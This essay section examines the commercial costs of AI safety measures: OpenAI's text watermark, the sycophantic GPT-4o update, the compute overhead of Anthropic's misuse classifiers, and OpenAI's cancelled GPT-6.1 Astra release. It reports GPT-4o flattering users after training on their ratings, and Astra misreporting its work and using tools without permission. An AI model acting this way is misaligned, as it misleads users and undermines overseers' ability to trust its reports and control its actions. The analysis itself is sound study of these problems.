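OpenAI released a text watermark in 2026 even though people could still get around it by rewriting the text, the main technical weakness it had given in 2024 as a reason for withholding one. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives compliance with the AI Act as the reason for extending OpenAI's marking to text. The technology had improved in other ways. textGrain preserves more variety than Aaronson's method, and OpenAI reports that it matched or exceeded the other methods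 it tested, including SynthID-Text. But if immaturity had caused the delay, the release should have followed an advance that dealt with the main weakness. Companies sometimes have to release things they consider unready because the law requires it, so the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI's earlier doubts were insincere. It suggests, however, that technical progress alone would not have ended the delay.

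OpenAI restricted the detector because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", as Rijo quotes it. That is reasonable given the figures, but it does not explain why ChatGPT's text outside the EU should remain unmarked, because a mark that outsiders cannot check cannot lead them to accuse the wrong person. Marking text everywhere could also have let a better detector identify it later, and nobody can add a mark to text that people have already copied and published.

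OpenAI moved faster with images and audio than with text. It began adding SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026, before Article 50 applied, and extended them to audio on 31 July. Anyone can check either with its public tool. OpenAI says text needed separate treatment because people can easily rewrite, translate or edit it. They can, but people also pass off ChatGPT's writing as their own in schools and offices every day, and they have more to lose from a text detector than from an image detector. Either the technical or the commercial reason would lead OpenAI to move slowest with text.

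If OpenAI had marked ChatGPT's text outside the EU in October 2026, it would have joined Google, which was already marking Gemini's text, and Anthropic, which was marking Claude's worldwide. Some companies still did not mark their text, but OpenAI could no longer assume that its largest competitors would gain if it added a watermark. By leaving most of ChatGPT's text unmarked, OpenAI became the rival without a watermark that its own survey had asked about, and it could attract people who had left Claude because of the watermark.

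OpenAI has a less commercial explanation for limiting the release. It said that starting in one region gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", and companies often introduce new systems gradually. It may also think that users outside the EU should be able to choose. The limited release doesn't show whether OpenAI was respecting its users' wishes or was afraid of losing them, because both motives often lead to the same decision.

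Fear of losing users nevertheless explains more of the delay than technical immaturity does. OpenAI had a tool that it described as effective in its own documents, it had asked users whether they would switch to a rival that didn't mark its text, and it marked ChatGPT's text only where it had little legal choice. The case that revenue protection caused the delay is stronger here than for any camera that Kodak held back, although OpenAI's doubts about accuracy and about acting alone were also reasonable. If OpenAI still leaves text unmarked elsewhere after it has had time to learn from the EU release, a gradual introduction will become a less convincing explanation.

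## AI safety measures that cost user approval, computing power or time, 2022–2026

OpenAI risked losing users if it watermarked ChatGPT's text. Other safety measures make an AI model more expensive to run, less pleasant to use or slower to reach the market. Researchers call any such drawback an alignment tax. Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what people want. According to Wiktionary, the computer scientist Paul Christiano used the term "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

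Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). The performance tax is the capability that the safer model loses, the development tax is the money and effort that go into aligning it, and the time-to-deployment tax is the delay before it is ready. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a similar split between performance, cost and date.

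Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra computing power that a safer model needs to do as well as the unaligned one. If it has to write two answers and keep the better one, it needs twice the computing power, a tax of 100%. If it has to write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike puts this at 40%, but that includes the first answer, which the unaligned model would have written too.)

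Aligning OpenAI's early models also took considerable money and time. Leike roughly guesses that aligning InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could align a new model in about three months because it could reuse much of the data and code.

This scheme has no separate category for user approval. A model that people like less is worth less to customers, so it carries a performance tax, though its benchmark scores may not fall. Developers see the loss in product metrics such as user ratings and return visits.

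### When a safety measure pays

A company that cares only about profit should adopt a safety measure if

R + A > L + C

where R is the revenue the measure brings in directly, A is the losses the company itself avoids, L is the revenue it loses, and C is the cost of developing and running the measure. For the digital product in the earlier Kodak example, R was 60 and L was 80, and the example left out A and C.

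People buy cameras, but few will pay extra for a watermark or a chatbot that disagrees with them. R is therefore usually small for a safety measure, so the decision depends mostly on A. But A includes only the harm that costs the company money, through lawsuits, fines or a damaged reputation. If a model causes harm worth 100 to other people and the company pays for 8 of it, A is 8.

Kodak lost business to rivals' digital cameras by waiting to adopt the technology. With AI safety measures, competition can instead discourage adoption, as it did with OpenAI's watermark, because a company that adopts a measure can lose business to a rival that skips it.

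Suppose a safety method would bring a chatbot company 2 units of revenue a year from customers who want it, save it 8 in expected losses, and cost 5 to run. If the company has no competitors, it loses only the revenue from people who give up chatbots altogether, say 3. It should adopt the method, since the total benefit of 10 exceeds the total cost of 8. If a rival offers a similar chatbot without the method, the lost revenue might rise to 12, which would bring the total cost to 17, more than the benefit.

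The rival's adoption of the method doesn't necessarily help, because a company that also adopts it gives up the chance to attract the rival's dissatisfied users. A rule that binds both companies, as the EU's did for watermarks, removes this problem. The lost revenue then falls back to about 3, and adopting the method costs each company less than it gains.

Customers, insurers, regulators and public opinion can reverse the effect of competition. An insurer could charge a developer more for omitting a safety measure, and a regulator could fine it. If these pressures raised A from 8 to 16, the method would be worth adopting even if a rival did not adopt it, since 18 is more than 17.

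Customers may prefer the safer product. Leike reports that people comparing answers significantly preferred those of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger but hard to use because it hadn't been trained to help. In Leike's counterexample, OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses, and two less restricted competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more widely used. Leike warns that the products also differed in other ways.

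Both examples fit the condition. Customers want a model that follows instructions, so R is large for that training. Most customers don't benefit from a restriction, and it occasionally gets in their way.

### The flattering ChatGPT of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, behavior that researchers call sycophancy.

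OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had already admitted in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

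Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings and use of ChatGPT with those of other users. The results were good, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company chose users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. Four said that users were more likely to return daily to a candidate version of ChatGPT that employees called HH than to the other candidates. Three said that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

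OpenAI says instead that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal review. The difference matters for judging motive. Managers who heard that the model flattered people had been told why its ratings might be high, but those who heard only that it felt odd may have trusted the ratings in good faith.

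OpenAI could have held the update back on its testers' advice, which turned out to be right, or tested for sycophancy directly. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, but OpenAI was still working on its own test and had not made it part of the release process. Technical immaturity is therefore a weak explanation for not using these measures, though a slow organization is a reasonable one. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account names who made the final decision.

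Neither account quotes anyone arguing that a less flattering chatbot would earn less. Nobody had to argue this, because Turley's team already used daily and weekly return visits as an important measure of success. Choosing the version with the best numbers therefore favoured future revenue even if nobody discussed money. Kodak's managers, by contrast, had to think about film sales to protect them.

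### Why flattery scores well

Experiments suggest that OpenAI's A/B test results were not a fluke. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what people had done about 50% more often. When given 2,000 posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

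In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI response that either supported or criticized them. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. In both experiments, people rated the flattering responses 9% higher for quality and rated their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. Those who received flattering responses also felt surer they were right and were less willing to apologize or make amends.

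The 13% is a difference between average answers on a seven-point scale, so it doesn't mean a company would lose 13% of its users by being honest. The participants were predicting their own behaviour after a single conversation. The live experiment probably also exaggerates how much honesty lowers user approval, because its critical chatbot was told to find fault with everyone. A balanced chatbot would agree with people who were right.

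Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the study in *Science* with a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that people described the flattering and critical chatbots as objective equally often. This weakens the argument that customers will demand safer models, because people can't easily reject flattery they take for an impartial opinion. The senior researcher, Dan Jurafsky, concludes that sycophancy needs regulation, as other safety problems do.

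Customers did object to HH, but its flattery was unusually crude. Users mocked it for saying that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The threat to OpenAI's reputation briefly outweighed HH's good ratings. Yet OpenAI went back to GG, a version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly acknowledged was also too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI thus declined to accept a performance tax, in Leike's sense.

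In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5, a less flattering model, the default. Outside experts said it worked better, including a team of Stanford psychiatrists who found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o. But some users found it cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. One of the goals he set was to raise the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again.

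OpenAI was also under pressure to make ChatGPT safer. By November it faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and the *Times* had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. OpenAI did not bring back HH, and it let customers choose a friendlier personality instead of making the chatbot more flattering for everyone. Still, the memo is direct evidence that a safer model can lose users' interest and that OpenAI's managers took this seriously.

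Making a model less flattering need not take much computing power. Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. The main drawback is lost user approval, which better engineering can only partly reduce because some people will always prefer to hear that they are right.

### Anthropic's classifiers and the cost of computing

Anthropic's misuse classifiers take computing power, though most users never notice them. The classifiers are additional AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers, and block material that would help someone make weapons capable of killing many people.

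*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) reported that its classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 more refusals per million requests. An earlier prototype had refused far more.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a version that needed much less computing power. They first replaced the two separate classifiers, one for questions and one for answers, with a single classifier that read each answer together with its question. This worked better but took 50% more computation. They then added a smaller classifier, which used about a third as much computation, to screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones, around 10%, to the larger one. On those figures, the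 pair uses 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of the computation needed to run the larger classifier on every exchange. More efficient models and software reduced this further.

The largest saving came from a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that Claude already calculates inside its network while writing an answer. The probe reuses those numbers, so it needs almost no extra computing power. It now does the first screening, and a second probe and a separate classifier together assess whatever it flags.

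| System | Added computing cost | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers, January 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38% |
| One classifier for question and answer | about 36% | – |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | about 7% | – |
| Probe first, then a probe and a classifier, January 2026 | about 1% | 0.05% |

The two middle figures for added computing are estimates based on ratios from Cunningham and colleagues. They are approximate because the tests used different models, but the same ratios give 0.9% for the final system, which agrees with the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. For a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the added cost would fall from $237 million to about $10 million.

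The low refusal rate comes from a month of what Cunningham and colleagues call shadow deployment, in which the system evaluates real conversations without affecting them. The rate is therefore good evidence of how often the system would interrupt people, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was already relying on the lower-compute version in January 2026.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that real-time classifiers were protecting Claude Opus 4 from its launch in May 2025, eight months before the more efficient design appeared. This suggests that computing overhead was not the obstacle. Anthropic called the overhead "moderate" without giving a number, and said it had greatly reduced mistaken refusals since the research stage. The overhead may therefore already have been below 23.7%, but it was presumably well above 1%.

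Anthropic made the decision under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself. The policy requires stronger protections once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached this point but could not rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. The classifiers had worked well but not perfectly in tests when Anthropic adopted them.

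The policy also changed the commercial calculation. If Opus 4 needed the protections, Anthropic could not release it without them under its own rules. The company was then weighing the cost of the classifiers against the revenue from a new model, and 23.7% more computing is a small expense compared with not being able to sell the model at all. Anthropic could have rewritten the policy, so this was a weaker constraint than a law, but breaking a public promise is embarrassing, which adds to A.

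The extra computing power that the classifiers required seems to have influenced how widely Anthropic used them. At first they covered only biological weapons, and approved customers could get exemptions. Sharma and colleagues said in 2025 that a 23.7% computing overhead was compatible with practical use, but Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote a year later that the overhead and refusals had limited practical use. This is easier to say once a replacement exists, but the effort that went into cutting the overhead 40-fold suggests that somebody at the company thought the first system used too much computing power.

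Google was also interested in screening that uses little computing power. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of running a less demanding filter before a more demanding one to a 2001 system for recognizing objects in images. A competitor can copy a safety measure much more easily if it takes 1% of its computing budget rather than a quarter, so this research can reduce the disadvantage of adopting such measures first.

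### A cancelled release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

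CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the concerns to researchers who tested the model inside the company. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become less honest about what it had and had not done. It had also become more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

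The decision was nearly the opposite of the one OpenAI made about GPT-4o. In April 2025 the company released a GPT-4o model that did well on its metrics, despite its testers' doubts. After reviewing that mistake, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Seventeen months later it cancelled a more capable model, partly because safety tests found deception.

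The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but OpenAI may have sacrificed less than it seems. Like Sasson's camera, the model was not good enough for the people who would have used it. An assistant that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a poor product for a business that depends on it, and OpenAI could have lost customers after a serious accident. The users who enjoyed flattery wanted the unsafe behaviour, but few people want an assistant to lie about whether it finished a job. Caution was therefore partly in OpenAI's commercial interest.

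According to Zeff, OpenAI planned to work instead on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. It therefore stood to lose sales of GPT-6.1 until one of those models was ready, along with any of the work it couldn't reuse.

A delay does less harm to a company if its competitors slow down as well. Earlier in September 2026, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to a photo caption in The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The call is not legally binding, but if each company believes that the others mean it, each expects to lose fewer customers by waiting. The statements could also be a way to win public approval without giving up much. The cancelled release is better evidence of concern for safety because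 OpenAI gave something up.

Cancelling one model is still different from accepting a lasting loss of users to rivals, the risk that OpenAI's watermark survey had suggested. The decision doesn't show what the company would do if a safety measure put it behind them for years.

### Safety measures that leave no record

All of these cases are public, which makes them a biased sample. A developer has good reason to announce a classifier that works or a dangerous model that it did not release. It has no reason to tell anyone when it quietly drops a promising safety method after tests show that users dislike it. Kodak similarly left its shelved digital camera out of its letters to shareholders.

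The effect could be large. Suppose developers adopt ten safety methods and drop another ten to protect revenue. If the public hears about nine of the adopted methods and two of the dropped ones, developers will seem to have adopted 82% of the methods, when they actually adopted 50%. With so few known cases, one more leaked refusal would noticeably change the apparent adoption rate.

The missing cases need not all reflect badly on developers. Developers must have abandoned many methods that didn't work, and researchers seldom publish failures. If those cases were public, technical immaturity would probably be the real explanation more often. News coverage also skews the record, because a company that hides a useful safety tool makes a better story than one that abandons a useless one. We can't correct for these effects without knowing how many methods developers tried.

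The known refusals became public in unusual ways. Internal documents that reached the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the dispute over the watermark. The GPT-4o update became a scandal because its flattery was obvious to users, and OpenAI then published a detailed review of its mistake. The review did not mention the Slack channel about sycophancy, which became public only because employees talked to reporters.
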